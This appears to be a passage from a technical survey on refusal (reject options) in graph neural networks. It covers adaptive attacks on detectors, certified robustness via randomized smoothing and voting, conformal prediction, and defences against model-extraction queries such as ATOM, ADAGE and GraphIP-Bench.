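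With the lowest weight on staying hidden, the attack on GFT became both stronger (0.58 instead of 0.48) and harder to detect (an AUC of 0.87 instead of 1.00), which contradicts a strict trade-off between strength and visibility. Kumar and Mishra conclude that no setting gives a strong attack that also escapes the detector, but that depends on what counts as escaping. If the scores of clean and attacked inputs both followed bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUC of 0.87 would catch only about half of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%, and a refusing model would answer the rest.

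The choice of detector matters too. Another attack on GFT imitates the typical representations of a wrong class. It had a success rate of 0.66 and reduced the AUC of two specialised detectors to 0.60 and 0.54, but the general two-sided test still had an AUC of 0.85.

The attack on GFT has more freedom than a real attacker would, because it changes the model's internal values directly, and the study found no input graph that would produce those values. The attack on GraphAny in these tests was much weaker than the study's best attack on the same model, which edited input features and reached 0.87 on Cora. Neither model refused anything in the experiments, which measured only how well the scores separate clean inputs from attacked ones.

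### When the refusal score depends on the attacked edges

Most of the reject options described so far are likely to have trouble with an attacker who knows the defence, because their refusal scores depend on the same edges that the attacker edits. NCwR's selection head takes vectors produced by message passing as input, AbstainGNN's refusing function is itself a GNN, and GNNSafe and NodeSafe average their energy scores over neighbours.

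Without a reject option, an attacker who wants an error needs a graph $A'$ within the budget for which $f(A') \ne y$. With one, the attacker needs

$$f(A') \ne y \quad\text{and}\quad g(A') \ge \theta.$$

The second condition rules out some attacks and adds none, so for the same classifier, refusal can't make it easier to get a wrong answer accepted. But both conditions depend on $A'$, which the attacker controls, so a single false edge can help satisfy both.

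GNNSafe, for example, averages a node's energy score with those of its neighbours, so an attacker can add neighbours with very low energy to bring a suspicious node's score below the threshold for refusal. The same neighbours may also change the node's predicted label. Yang and colleagues showed that extreme scores distort this kind of averaging, but they studied unfamiliar nodes rather than nodes chosen by an attacker.

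No published test has pitted these trained reject options and averaged detectors against an adaptive attacker, so for them the argument is an inference. The Confidence Trap tests it for a simpler score, the classifier's own confidence, which edge changes moved in either direction. GOOD-AT's design also reflects the concern. Li and colleagues gave their detectors the raw node features because changes to nearby edges can make the GCN's vectors unreliable.

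An attacker who can change only edges couldn't influence a refusal score that ignores edges, but such a score couldn't detect false edges either. AbstainGNN also refused much less accurately on clean graphs when its refusing function ignored edges. A score could instead use information the attacker can't change, such as a record of when each edge appeared, if the owner has one.

Dependence on the edges also doesn't guarantee that an attacker will succeed. The attacker has to use the same limited budget to change the label and keep the score acceptable, and those aims can conflict. Keeping the score acceptable reduced the damage by about half against GOOD-AT and by two thirds on GraphAny, but didn't reduce it on GFT at the lowest setting.

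An attacker who only wants the model to refuse faces no such conflict, and an obvious change is more likely to make it do so than a hidden one.

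## What can be proved about refusing

A certificate is a proof that a given prediction cannot change under any attack within a stated budget. Unlike an experiment, it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Most certificates for GNNs concern models that always answer, but some results bear directly on refusal, and one of them limits how much refusal can add. (AbstainGNN's bound is no help here, since it holds only for inputs from the same source as the training data.)

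### Refusal can at most double the budget

If computing time doesn't matter, any method that detects tampering with a graph can be turned into one that labels the graph correctly despite the tampering, as long as the attacker's budget is halved. Tramèr (2021) proved this for images in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, and the argument carries over to graphs.

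Let $d(G, G')$ be the number of edits that separate two graphs on the same nodes. Take a clean graph $G$ with the right label $y$, and suppose that a refusing model accepts $G$ and labels it $y$. Suppose also that it makes no mistake on any graph it accepts within $2k$ edits of $G$. From this model one can build a classifier that never refuses and withstands $k$ edits. It receives an altered graph $\hat G$ with $d(G, \hat G) \le k$ and proceeds as follows:

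1. Run the refusing model on $\hat G$. If it answers, return that answer.
2. If it refuses, go through all graphs within $k$ edits of $\hat G$ until the model accepts one, and return the label of that graph.

The search always succeeds, because the clean graph $G$ is itself within $k$ edits of $\hat G$. It may stop at some other accepted graph $G'$ first, but that does no harm. By the triangle inequality,

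$$d(G, G') \le d(G, \hat G) + d(\hat G, G') \le k + k = 2k,$$

and the model makes no mistakes on accepted graphs in that range, so the label of $G'$ is also $y$. Error-correcting codes work the same way: a code that can detect $2k$ flipped bits can correct $k$ of them.

The averaging model in the first section happens to show exactly this factor. It stayed correct with up to two added edges when it could not refuse, and avoided errors with up to four when it could.

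Nobody could run the search on a graph as large as Cora, since more than $10^{30}$ graphs lie within five edge changes. The theorem therefore describes what is possible with unlimited computation, and a refusing model may still be the only practical way to get the protection. Small molecules are an exception. A molecule with 18 atoms has 153 pairs of atoms, so fewer than 12,000 graphs lie within two edge changes, and a computer could try them all.

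Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that withstands $k$ edits can be turned into a refusing model that withstands $2k$. The model refuses whenever some graph within $k$ edits of the input gets a different label from the input. If an attacker makes $2k$ edits and the model still answers, undoing half of them gives a graph within $k$ edits of both the clean graph and the altered one. The classifier labels this halfway graph correctly because it withstands $k$ edits, and the altered graph must have the same label because the model did not refuse, so the answer is right. However, the model also refuses every clean graph whose predicted label can be changed with $k$ or fewer edits.

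These theorems always count refusing an altered graph as a success, so they offer no protection against an attacker who wants the model to refuse. The first proof also requires the model to be reliable on every graph within $2k$ edits. A model that is reliable only on plausible graphs, such as those that Nettack's rules allow, might err on an implausible graph that the search finds.

Tramèr used the first theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors for images. One of them reportedly kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of size 2.9, counting refusals of attacked images as successes. If so, the search would give a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, while the best known classifier had 30%. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed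 attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

The check doesn't prove that a detector fails. Tramèr's suspicion also depends on the judgement that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data rather than computing power, and the search adds only computing power. If someone found a way to make classifiers robust with computing time alone, a very strong detector would be less surprising. The same suspicion would have been justified for Kumar and Mishra's GraphAny detector, which scored perfectly against fixed attacks but not against an adaptive one.

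### Certificates from a random vote

The converse theorem suggests a practical rule of refusing whenever a certificate fails. Randomized smoothing is the most widely used way to get a certificate for GNNs. The model classifies thousands of randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common label.

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, adapted this to graphs by using separate probabilities for removing and adding edges. Each copy loses each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and gains each missing edge with probability $p_+$. Using a single probability for both would add too many random edges. In Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes and about six neighbours per node, flipping each pair of nodes with a probability of 1% would give every node about 28 random neighbours.

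The vote resists attack because an altered graph and its original produce many of the same copies. The calculation is simplest when the copies only lose edges ($p_+ = 0$). Let $p$ be the share of copies that vote for the winning class, and suppose that an attacker adds $r$ edges. With probability $p_-^r$, a copy of the altered graph loses all of them and is then an ordinary copy of the clean graph. The winner's share is therefore still at least $p \cdot p_-^r$, and it keeps its majority if

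$$p \cdot p_-^r > \tfrac12 .$$

If the attacker deletes $r$ edges instead, the altered graph can produce only those copies of the clean graph that lack all $r$ edges, which are a fraction $p_-^r$ of the total. In the worst case, all the votes against the winner were in that fraction. The winner's new share is then $1 - (1-p)/p_-^r$, which is a majority if

$$p > 1 - \tfrac12\, p_-^r .$$

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the model's owner estimates a lower bound from the votes. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 copies, a confidence level of 99.9% and, in some experiments, $p_- = 0.8$ and $p_+ = 0$. With those settings, if 9,950 copies vote for one class, the lower bound on $p$ is 99.2%. By the formulas above, the answer then withstands any 18 deletions or any three additions. Even a unanimous vote would certify only 29 deletions, because 10,000 copies are too few to rule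 out a very small share of votes for other classes. With the same two probabilities, Bojchevski and colleagues measured similar values for edits to node features. The average certified radius (the largest number of edits the certificate covers) was 18.7 deletions or 2.1 additions.

### When the vote is too close

The model refuses to answer when the vote is too close. If the lower bound on the winner's share is not above one half, the owner can't be sure that another 10,000 copies would give the same winner. A more cautious owner can also have the model refuse every input whose certified radius is below a chosen threshold.

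This protects better than the figure of three additions suggests. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that the graph the owner receives may already be corrupted. If an attacker has added 18 edges, the clean graph is 18 deletions away from the received one. A deletion radius of 18 on the received graph therefore guarantees that the clean graph would have had the same answer. With between four and 18 added edges, an attacker may be able to swing the vote, but can't produce a near-unanimous vote for a new class. The model gives the answer it would have given on the clean graph, or it refuses. (Tramèr's factor of two doesn't apply directly here, because a budget of additions alone isn't a distance: undoing an addition is a deletion.)

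Such a rule doesn't detect attacks. It refuses a clean node whose neighbours point to different classes, and it answers on an attacked graph if the vote remains lopsided. Answering does no harm if the attack is within the budget, because the answer hasn't changed. But an attacker who exceeds the budget can produce a near-unanimous vote for the wrong class, and the model will give a wrong answer with a valid certificate. The same happens if the classifier was already wrong on the clean graph, because a certificate proves only that an answer is stable.

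In the worst case, adding one edge would also be enough to make a cautious model refuse. With $p_- = 0.8$, the added edge survives in a fifth of the copies. If it flips all their votes, the winner's share falls from 99.5% to about 80% and the deletion radius falls from 18 to three.

### What recent certificates guarantee

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both labels correctly and certifies for the stated budget. If the model refuses everything it can't certify, certified accuracy is also the share of clean inputs that it answers correctly.

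| Method | What the attacker may change | Dataset | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing alone | 20 edges deleted | Cora-ML | 48.8% |
| AuditVotes, without its vote filter | 20 edges deleted | Cora-ML | 61.4% |
| Smoothing alone | 20 edges added | Cora-ML | 14.0% |
| AuditVotes, without its vote filter | 20 edges added | Cora-ML | 71.2% |
| GNNCert with AuditVotes' rewiring | 7 edges added or deleted | Cora-ML | 74.2% |
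| PGNNCert | up to 25 changes to the training graph | Cora-ML | 58.8% |
| GraphProt | a small backdoor trigger | AIDS | 36.0% |
| GraphProt | a small backdoor trigger | NCI1 | 24.1% |

AuditVotes, which dates from 2025 and appeared at a security conference in November 2026, adds two steps to smoothing. Before each vote, it repairs the noisy copy by removing edges between nodes with dissimilar features and adding edges between similar ones. After the vote, it discards the copies on which the classifier had low confidence. This second step is also a kind of refusal, but it rejects individual copies rather than the input.

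With the filter, certified accuracy on Cora-ML rises from 61.4% to 66.7% against deletions and from 71.2% to 71.3% against additions. But the theorem behind the filter is wrong as stated, although this doesn't affect the figures without the filter. The theorem uses the winner's share of the surviving votes but calculates the effect of an attack as if no copies had been discarded. Suppose that $p_- = 0.5$ and that the classifier confidently votes A whenever one particular edge is present. When that edge is missing, it is unsure 99% of the time and confidently votes B otherwise. Of 200 copies, about 100 vote A, one votes B and the filter discards 99. A has 99% of the surviving votes, so the theorem certifies it against the loss of one edge, yet if an attacker deletes that particular edge, every surviving vote is for B. Counting the discarded copies as votes against the winner would make the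 certificate sound but reduce its radius.

The accuracy against added edges is high probably because the answers depend very little on the original edges. In that experiment, $p_+$ was 0.2 and $p_-$ was 0.6, so an average node in Cora-ML keeps about two real neighbours in each copy and gains about 560 false ones. Without repair, a GCN can do no better than guess among the seven classes, which explains the 14%. The repair step chooses edges by feature similarity. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case. If every pair of nodes flips with probability one half, certified accuracy no longer depends on the budget, because the copies contain no information about the graph. An attacker can't mislead a model through edges it doesn't use, but ignoring the edges defeats the purpose of using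 a GNN, and this certificate doesn't cover edits to features.

GNNCert, an older method that Lai and colleagues also improved, uses no randomness. It sorts the edges into 20 groups with a fixed formula (a hash function), and the classifier votes once on each group. Each added or deleted edge belongs to one group, so it can change only one vote and shift the lead by at most two. A 17-to-3 vote therefore withstands seven edge changes. The repair step raised certified accuracy against seven changes from 65.1% to 74.2%.

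In 2025, Li, Pang and colleagues, in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, used the same idea against poisoning. Their method, PGNNCert, splits the training graph into $S$ parts and trains a separate classifier on each, so that a poisoned edge or node spoils only one or two classifiers. If the winning class has $n_a$ votes and the runner-up $n_b$, the answer is safe as long as the number of spoiled classifiers is at most

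$$P = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - \tau}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\tau$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. In one experiment on Cora-ML, Li, Pang and colleagues used 60 classifiers and certified a radius of 25 for 58.8% of the test nodes. A vote of 55 to five gives exactly that radius. In this version of the method, an injected node counts once, however many edges it has, but a changed edge between existing nodes counts twice. The radius therefore covers 25 injected nodes but only 12 changed edges.

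An owner could refuse whenever the lead is too small for the amount of poisoning they fear. The formula also works when the training data is already poisoned, since it limits how far the vote can be from the one clean data would have produced. But PGNNCert assumes a clean graph at test time and requires training $S$ times as many classifiers. It also protects whole-graph classification less well. On PROTEINS, certified accuracy fell from 74.4% without an attack to 51.8% for five changed edges, 26.0% for ten and zero for 15.

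*GraphProt* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) certifies whole-graph classifiers that may contain a backdoor. It classifies many small random samples of the graph's nodes and takes a vote, assuming that most samples miss the trigger. Each sample keeps 20% of the nodes, which is three nodes in a graph of 16, about the average size in the AIDS dataset. If a trigger covered four of those 16 nodes, 58% of the samples would include at least one node of it, so even a unanimous vote could not be certified against it.

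GraphProt's certified accuracies are too low to be of much use. NCI1 has two classes of roughly equal size, so a model that gave every molecule the same label would be right about half the time, and no trigger could change its answer. Against an actual backdoor attack, GraphProt's accuracy was higher than guaranteed, at 56.4% on AIDS and 40.3% on NCI1, but the NCI1 figure is still below chance.

### Refusing when several labels remain

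Conformal prediction, which Bhaskar and colleagues used as a baseline for NCwR, gives a different sort of guarantee. It returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The owner takes $n$ labelled nodes that played no part in training and notes the probability that the model gives to the right label of each. The threshold $t$ is a low value on that list. For 90%, it is the value at position $\lfloor 0.1(n+1) \rfloor$ counting from the bottom, or the 50th lowest of 500. For a new node $x$, the set is

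$$C(x) = \{\, y : p_y(x) \ge t \,\}.$$

If the new node is exchangeable with the $n$ others, meaning that any of the $n+1$ nodes could equally well have been the new one, its right label falls below the threshold at most 10% of the time. This holds however good or bad the classifier is, though a poor classifier produces larger sets.

If a model answers only when the prediction set contains exactly one label, the 90% guarantee may not hold for the nodes it answers, because the guarantee applies to all nodes together. If the model answers 60% of the nodes, all the misses could be among them, and the error rate on answered nodes could be as high as 10/60, or about 17%. In general, this error rate, called the selective risk, is at most the permitted miss rate divided by the coverage, the fraction of nodes answered.

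An attack breaks exchangeability because the attacker alters the new node but not the $n$ held-out ones. If an attack gives a wrong class a probability of 95%, the set will contain only that class, and the model will answer. The original guarantee doesn't limit how often this happens.

Robust versions of conformal prediction restore the guarantee for attacks within a set budget by calculating how far such an attack could have moved each score. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) used randomized smoothing to do this for images. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) extended the approach to discrete data such as graphs and to attacks on the held-out data.

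Suppose, for example, that the smoothing scores are vote shares, that the copies are made only by deleting edges, each with probability $p_- = 0.8$, and that the threshold is 0.3. If an attacker may have added up to three edges, a class with a share of $s$ on the received graph could have had a share of up to $s/0.8^3$ on the clean one. The robust set must therefore include every class with a share of at least $0.3 \times 0.8^3$, or about 0.15. With shares of 0.80, 0.17 and 0.03, the model would answer if it used the ordinary set, which contains one label, but it refuses because the robust set contains two. Against 20 added edges, the robust set would have to include any class with more than about 0.35% of the votes, so the model would answer only when the vote was almost unanimous.

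### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

An edit budget doesn't apply to generated graphs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Perturbations* a guarantee that doesn't need one. It holds even if the attacker knows the model and the training data and can choose any test inputs.

Their algorithm first fits a classifier to the training data. It then looks for a second classifier of the same type that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. Nothing in the training data shows which is right, so the model refuses the inputs on which they disagree. The algorithm repeats this search until no classifier that fits the training data equally well disagrees with the first on many of the inputs the model still answers. Suppose, for example, that the true rule labels numbers in some interval positive and all others negative. The training data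 has positives from 2 to 5 and negatives at 0 and 7. A test input of 6 could be either, and if an attacker sends many such inputs, the model will refuse them.

With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, the model wrongly answers at most a fraction of about $\sqrt{d/n}$ of the test inputs and refuses at most about the same fraction of ordinary inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the type of classifier, which is the largest number of inputs that classifiers of that type can label in every possible way. No such limit is possible for how many of the attacker's inputs the model refuses, because all of them may be meaningless.

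The assumptions are hard to meet with a GNN. Some classifier of the chosen type must make no errors on either the ordinary inputs or the attacker's. The model must see the whole batch of test inputs before it answers any of them, and the training examples must be independent, which linked nodes are not. The bound is also of little use for large networks. A VC dimension of 100 and 10,000 examples would give a bound of about 10% before the logarithmic factors, but a small GCN for Cora has over 20,000 weights and is trained on only 140 labelled papers.

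Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* that refusal is sometimes necessary. Their attacker can move an input any distance in the space of the network's internal features, but only along a few randomly chosen directions. Any classifier that must always answer fails against this attacker, however well separated the classes are. A model that answers only when a training example is close by can do well if the classes are far enough apart and the space has many dimensions.

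This doesn't contradict Tramèr's theorem, because Tramèr's search needs a list of the changes the attacker might have made, and here the model isn't given the directions. But it's unclear whether real attacks on graphs look like this. The best feature attack that Mafi and colleagues found takes its direction from the model's weights rather than choosing it at random.

### When the altered graph deserves a new label

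Most of these results assume that the correct label stays the same under any change within the attacker's budget. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) questioned this assumption in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. People can usually tell whether an altered photograph still shows a cat, but few can tell from an altered citation network whether a paper still belongs to its original subject.

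Gosch and colleagues used artificial graphs because the best possible classifier for them is known. Suppose there are two classes, edges within a class are five times as likely as edges between classes, and a node's features favour neither class. Each neighbour in class A then multiplies the odds for A by about five, and each neighbour in class B divides them by about five. A node with two neighbours in A has odds of 25 to 1 for A. If an attacker adds two neighbours in B, the odds become even, and a third makes them 5 to 1 for B. Gosch and colleagues call a classifier over-robust if it still answers A at that point, despite the good evidence for B. They found over-robustness in every GNN they tested. They also found that, for most nodes, commonly used attack budgets allow many graphs in which the best answer has changed.

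There is some reason to doubt certificates with large budgets. Nodes in Cora-ML have about six neighbours on average, so an attacker who adds 20 edges to a typical node can easily outnumber its real neighbours. If an answer can't change under such an attack, it can depend only slightly on the neighbours. Tramèr found a similar problem with a detector for handwritten digits, whose reported budget was larger than the typical distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit.

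Whether a model should refuse on such a graph depends on what the label describes. A molecule's label is a property of the molecule itself, so an altered molecule should get its own label, and the model should refuse only if it can't classify the molecule reliably. A fraudster, however, is still a fraudster after paying reliable customers. Those payments add edges to the graph, but edges are only evidence of whether a customer is reliable, and the attacker has manufactured some of that evidence. The best classifier for the artificial graphs treats every edge as genuine, so it would switch to "reliable" after enough payments. If the bank suspects that some edges aren't genuine, it has a reason to refuse even when one label looks much more likely than the other.

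## Refusing generated queries meant to copy a model

The fraudster in the last example wants one wrong answer, but an attacker can also profit from a model's right answers. In model extraction, the attacker sends queries to a GNN that a company runs as an online service, records the answers, and trains a second network to give the same ones. This copy saves the attacker the cost of gathering data and training a model from scratch, and lets the attacker look for weaknesses without sending the service any more queries.

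Researchers measure success in two ways. If $f$ is the original and $f'$ the copy, the copy's accuracy is $P(f'(x) = y)$, and its agreement with the original (usually called fidelity) is $P(f'(x) = f(x))$. The copy is right whenever it agrees with the original and the original is right, so

$$P(f'(x)=y) \;\ge\; P(f(x)=y) + P(f'(x)=f(x)) - 1.$$

A copy that agrees 92% of the time with a model that is 80% accurate is therefore at least 72% accurate itself.

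Many extraction attacks query real nodes or public graphs. StealGNN (2024) needs no real data, because it trains a generator to make up the queries. A service that could recognise made-up graphs could refuse them. The service could also track each user's queries over time and refuse users who seem to be copying the model.

### Recognising a generated graph

In *Generated Graph Detection*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers that take one graph and label it real or generated. They list model stealing among the possible misuses of generated graphs, but none of their tests involves stealing a model.

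The real graphs came from seven datasets of molecules, social networks and collaborations. The team used eight generators to imitate them, from neural networks to a 1959 method that places edges at random. To avoid easy cases, it kept only the 20% of generated graphs that most resembled real ones on six measurements, including size, density and diameter.

Of the three classifiers compared, the "end-to-end" one is an ordinary GCN with two classes, real and generated. The contrastive one first learns, without labels, to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same graph, and a simpler classifier then sorts the vectors. The metric-learning one predicts whether two graphs belong to the same class, and compares each new graph with ten known real graphs and ten known generated ones.

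The four test settings differ in whether the datasets and generators also appeared in training. The table gives accuracies, with guessing at 50%.

| Setting | Datasets | Generators | End-to-end | Contrastive | Metric learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world | seen | seen | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| Open generator | seen | unseen | 78% | 82% | 79% |
| Open set | unseen | seen | 82% | 85% | 78% |
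| Open world | unseen | unseen | 76% | 83% | 74% |

The first two rows use a mixture of all seven datasets, while the last two use only COLLAB and Twitch, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. In the closed world, the contrastive classifier scored 84% on COLLAB and 90% on Twitch. Its accuracy on the two together was 85% when it had seen neither in training and 83% when the generators were new as well, which is a small loss. Classifiers that used only the six measurements got 64% to 65% in the open world, so the networks had learned something beyond size and density.

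Ma and colleagues concluded that their solution could hold "for a decent while", but their experiments give little support for that forecast. The three "unseen" generators (GraphRNN, SBMGNN and GraphVAE) were new to the classifiers but date from 2018 and 2019, no later than the newest generators used in training. None of the eight generators is a diffusion model, a type that has since become common. The experiments also tested only fixed attacks, in which no generator was set up to fool the classifier. An attacker who expects a detector can train a similar one and discard the graphs it flags.

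Even a detector that stayed accurate would be awkward to use for refusal. If the 17% error rate in the open world is the same for real and generated graphs, the service would refuse 17% of real graphs. Some honest customers also submit generated graphs. For example, if a chemist used a generator to propose new molecules and a GNN service to predict their properties, a service with a perfect detector would refuse every query.

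### ATOM classifies the user

Monitoring a sequence of queries avoids this problem, at least in principle, because the pattern can reveal an attack even if no single query looks strange. *ATOM* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that decides after each query whether the user is an attacker. In its setting, the provider holds the graph and users ask about nodes in it, so the queries never involve a generated graph.

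For each query, ATOM averages the GNN's vectors for the node and its neighbours. It then scales the result by how well connected the node is, measured by its k-core value. (A node has a k-core value of 3 if it belongs to a group in which everyone has at least three neighbours within the group, but to no such group for four.) If $h_T$ is the resulting vector for query number $T$, ATOM also computes the change since the previous query,

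$$\delta_T = h_T - h_{T-1}.$$

A recurrent network, which carries memory from one query to the next, takes a learned mixture of $h_T$ and $\delta_T$ as input. A reinforcement-learning step then makes the decision. Its rewards penalise the model for missing an attacker, and even more heavily for putting nearly everyone in the same category.

Records of real attacks are scarce, so the team simulated attacks with three algorithms that pick the most informative nodes to query. They kept only the query sequences that produced a good copy of the model and mixed them with sequences from legitimate users. The table gives recall (the share of attackers caught) and F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged users who are attackers). Precision can be calculated from these two numbers.

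| Dataset | F1 | Attackers caught | Flagged users who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87% | 94% | about 81% |
| Citeseer | 79% | 86% | about 73% |
| PubMed | 83% | 92% | about 76% |
| Cornell (web pages) | 90% | 96% | about 84% |
| Wisconsin (web pages) | 81% | 91% | about 74% |

ATOM had the highest F1 on all five datasets, though on Cora a general-purpose time-series model called TimesNet reached 82%. PRADA, an older detector designed for image models, did worst, catching only 13% to 19% of the attackers. It assumes that the distances between a normal user's queries follow a bell curve, which Cheng and colleagues consider unrealistic.

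If attackers and legitimate users were equally common in the Cora test, the 81% precision in the last column means that ATOM flagged about 22% of the legitimate users. Where attackers are rare, nearly all flagged users would be legitimate. Refusing a user also does more harm than refusing one graph, because it blocks all of that user's later queries.

Detection may also come too late. Over the first quarter of the queries, all the detectors performed about equally well because they had little evidence to work with. ATOM pulled ahead only after that, when the attacker already had a quarter of the answers. The experiments measure how well ATOM classifies users, but not how good a copy the attacker could train on the answers received before detection, which the service's owner would want to know.

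The team also used a fixed set of attacks, training and testing ATOM on simulations from the same three algorithms. They left attackers who spread their queries over several accounts to future work.

### ADAGE distorts answers and never refuses

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025) makes each user's answers less reliable as that user's queries become more varied. It does not try to identify attackers or their queries, so it has no detection rate, and it never blocks a request.

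The idea is that copying a whole model takes queries from all over the graph, while a typical customer stays in one part of it. ADAGE first divides the training graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with many edges among themselves, and computes the average vector of each. It assigns every query to the community with the nearest average. If $\tau$ is the share of communities that a user has touched so far, the service scrambles that user's next answer with probability

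$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\eta(1-2\tau)}}.$$

It scrambles an answer by swapping the probability of the predicted class with that of a randomly drawn class. For services that return node vectors instead of labels, it adds noise that grows with $\tau$.

The main test used ACM, a network of 3,025 papers in three classes. With about 226 queries and no defence, the attacker's copies were 85% to 89% accurate, depending on the type of GNN. With ADAGE, they were 30% to 37% accurate, about what guessing would give. Users who stayed within one community lost at most about four percentage points of accuracy. Adding the same large amount of noise to the answers every user received also stopped the copying, but left ordinary users with 35% to 43% accuracy.

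The defence starts late under this formula. With $\eta = 10$, the value Xu and colleagues use, a user whose queries have reached 10% of the communities gets a scrambled answer about once in 3,000 queries. The rate rises to about once in 56 at 30%, once in two at 50%, and almost every query at 70%. The user therefore keeps early answers that are almost all unscrambled.

An attacker could try to stay in this early phase by querying only a few communities. The team tested an attacker who knew the communities perfectly against a service that returns node vectors. This attacker's copy reached 55% accuracy, compared with 32% for an attacker without that knowledge and 87% with no defence. Answers from a few communities are evidently not enough to copy the whole model. Repeating each query up to 200 times and averaging the answers made little difference. With 2,000 repetitions, the copy came within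 about 14 percentage points of the undefended result, but that takes roughly 450,000 queries.

An attacker with several accounts is a more serious threat, because ADAGE counts $\tau$ separately for each one. If each account's queries fall in no more than a quarter of the communities, the service scrambles fewer than 1% of the answers, however much of the graph the accounts cover together. When the service returns vectors, ADAGE can transform them differently for each account, which makes them harder to combine. Labels can't be transformed this way, so Xu and colleagues rely on identity checks and on making queries more expensive.

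An owner could turn ADAGE into a reject option by refusing all further queries once $\tau$ passes a limit. This would be more honest towards customers with varied needs, such as a bank's auditor who checks accounts in every region. ADAGE gives the auditor wrong answers without warning, whereas a refusal would at least send the case to someone else. But a thief would also learn from the refusal exactly when to switch accounts.

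### Twelve attacks against twelve defences

*GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of copying. It ran twelve attacks against twelve defences on ten graphs, with the same data splits and query limits for all. Without a defence, the best attacks produced copies that agreed with the original more than 90% of the time on most of the graphs. These attacks needed only a quarter as many queries as there were test nodes, or 250 queries on Cora.

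Some attacks need even fewer queries. In its original test on a network of 18,333 researchers, an attack called CEGA used 300 queries to reach 93% agreement with the model it was copying. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) also covers extraction with few queries. Such attacks are a problem for any defence that has to monitor a user for a while before it reacts.

Three of the twelve attacks are versions of StealGNN, which generates its own queries. On the seven graphs in the core test, the best of the three averaged 90% agreement, higher than any attack that used real data. Most of the attacks that rely on real graphs dropped to 16–22% agreement without them.

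These numbers warrant caution. The StealGNN versions train on the same generated queries whatever the query limit, so their results are weak evidence of how few queries they need. One version scored 90% on Cora, compared with 74% for the nearest setting in the original study. On the three graphs outside the core test, attacks that rely on real data did just as well in the "data-free" setting as with real data, which suggests the restriction wasn't enforced there.

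Most of the twelve defences didn't stop the copying. Five of them aren't meant to, and only help an owner prove later that a copy is stolen. Even those often failed. On a network of computer products, four watermarks were fully recognisable in the original model, but the owner recovered between 0% and 59% of the signal from the copies. Adding noise to the answers or returning only the label left the copy's agreement with the original within about five points of its undefended level. Rounding the probabilities coarsely reduced agreement by 5 to 15 points more for some attacks, including those with generated queries.

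### The three query detectors in GraphIP-Bench

Zhao and colleagues group three of the defences separately because they react to suspicious queries. All three come from work on image models. Only PRADA, the detector that did so badly in the ATOM experiments, resembles refusal, because it filters queries by their distances from one another. AdaptMisinfo gives wrong answers to queries that look suspicious, and GradRedir changes the returned probabilities to push the copy's training in the wrong direction.

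The next table shows how much each defense worsened service for ordinary users and how well two attacks did against it. One attack queries real nodes, and the other is the StealGNN version with the best average.

| Graph | Defence | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Copy's agreement, real queries | Copy's agreement, generated queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | PRADA | 79% | 40% | 42% | 39% |
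| Cora | AdaptMisinfo | 79% | 41% | 59% | 57% |
| Cora | GradRedir | 79% | 80% | 93% | 90% |
| CiteSeer | PRADA | 68% | 69% | 34% | 31% |
| CiteSeer | AdaptMisinfo | 68% | 40% | 60% | 57% |
| CiteSeer | GradRedir | 68% | 68% | 92% | 88% |
| PubMed | PRADA | 78% | 78% | 60% | 60% |
| PubMed | AdaptMisinfo | 78% | 44% | 62% | 62% |
| PubMed | GradRedir | 78% | 78% | 95% | 95% |

GradRedir hardly affected copying. For most attacks on these graphs, the agreement was identical to when the service returned only labels, so the attackers were probably learning from the labels, which GradRedir seldom changes. AdaptMisinfo cut copying substantially, but it also lowered accuracy for ordinary users by between 8 and 44 points across all ten graphs.

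PRADA sharply reduced copying on CiteSeer and PubMed without hurting ordinary users, and on six of the ten graphs they lost about three points or less. But they lost 23 points on RomanEmpire, where neighbours often belong to different classes, and 39 on Cora, a citation network much like CiteSeer. The benchmark used PRADA's default threshold on every graph. Ordinary queries probably triggered the defence on Cora but not on CiteSeer. If so, choosing a threshold for each graph might avoid much of the loss.

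PRADA's success in GraphIP-Bench is hard to reconcile with the ATOM experiments, where it missed more than 80% of the attackers. The two teams adapted PRADA to graphs differently. GraphIP-Bench also measures the effect on copies and doesn't report detection or false alarm rates, so readers can't tell which queries PRADA acted on.

The low agreement figures may also overstate how well the defences work, because they compare the copy with the defended model. On Cora, the model defended by AdaptMisinfo is right only 41% of the time, so a copy that often disagrees with it could still be fairly accurate if training averages out some of the deliberate errors.

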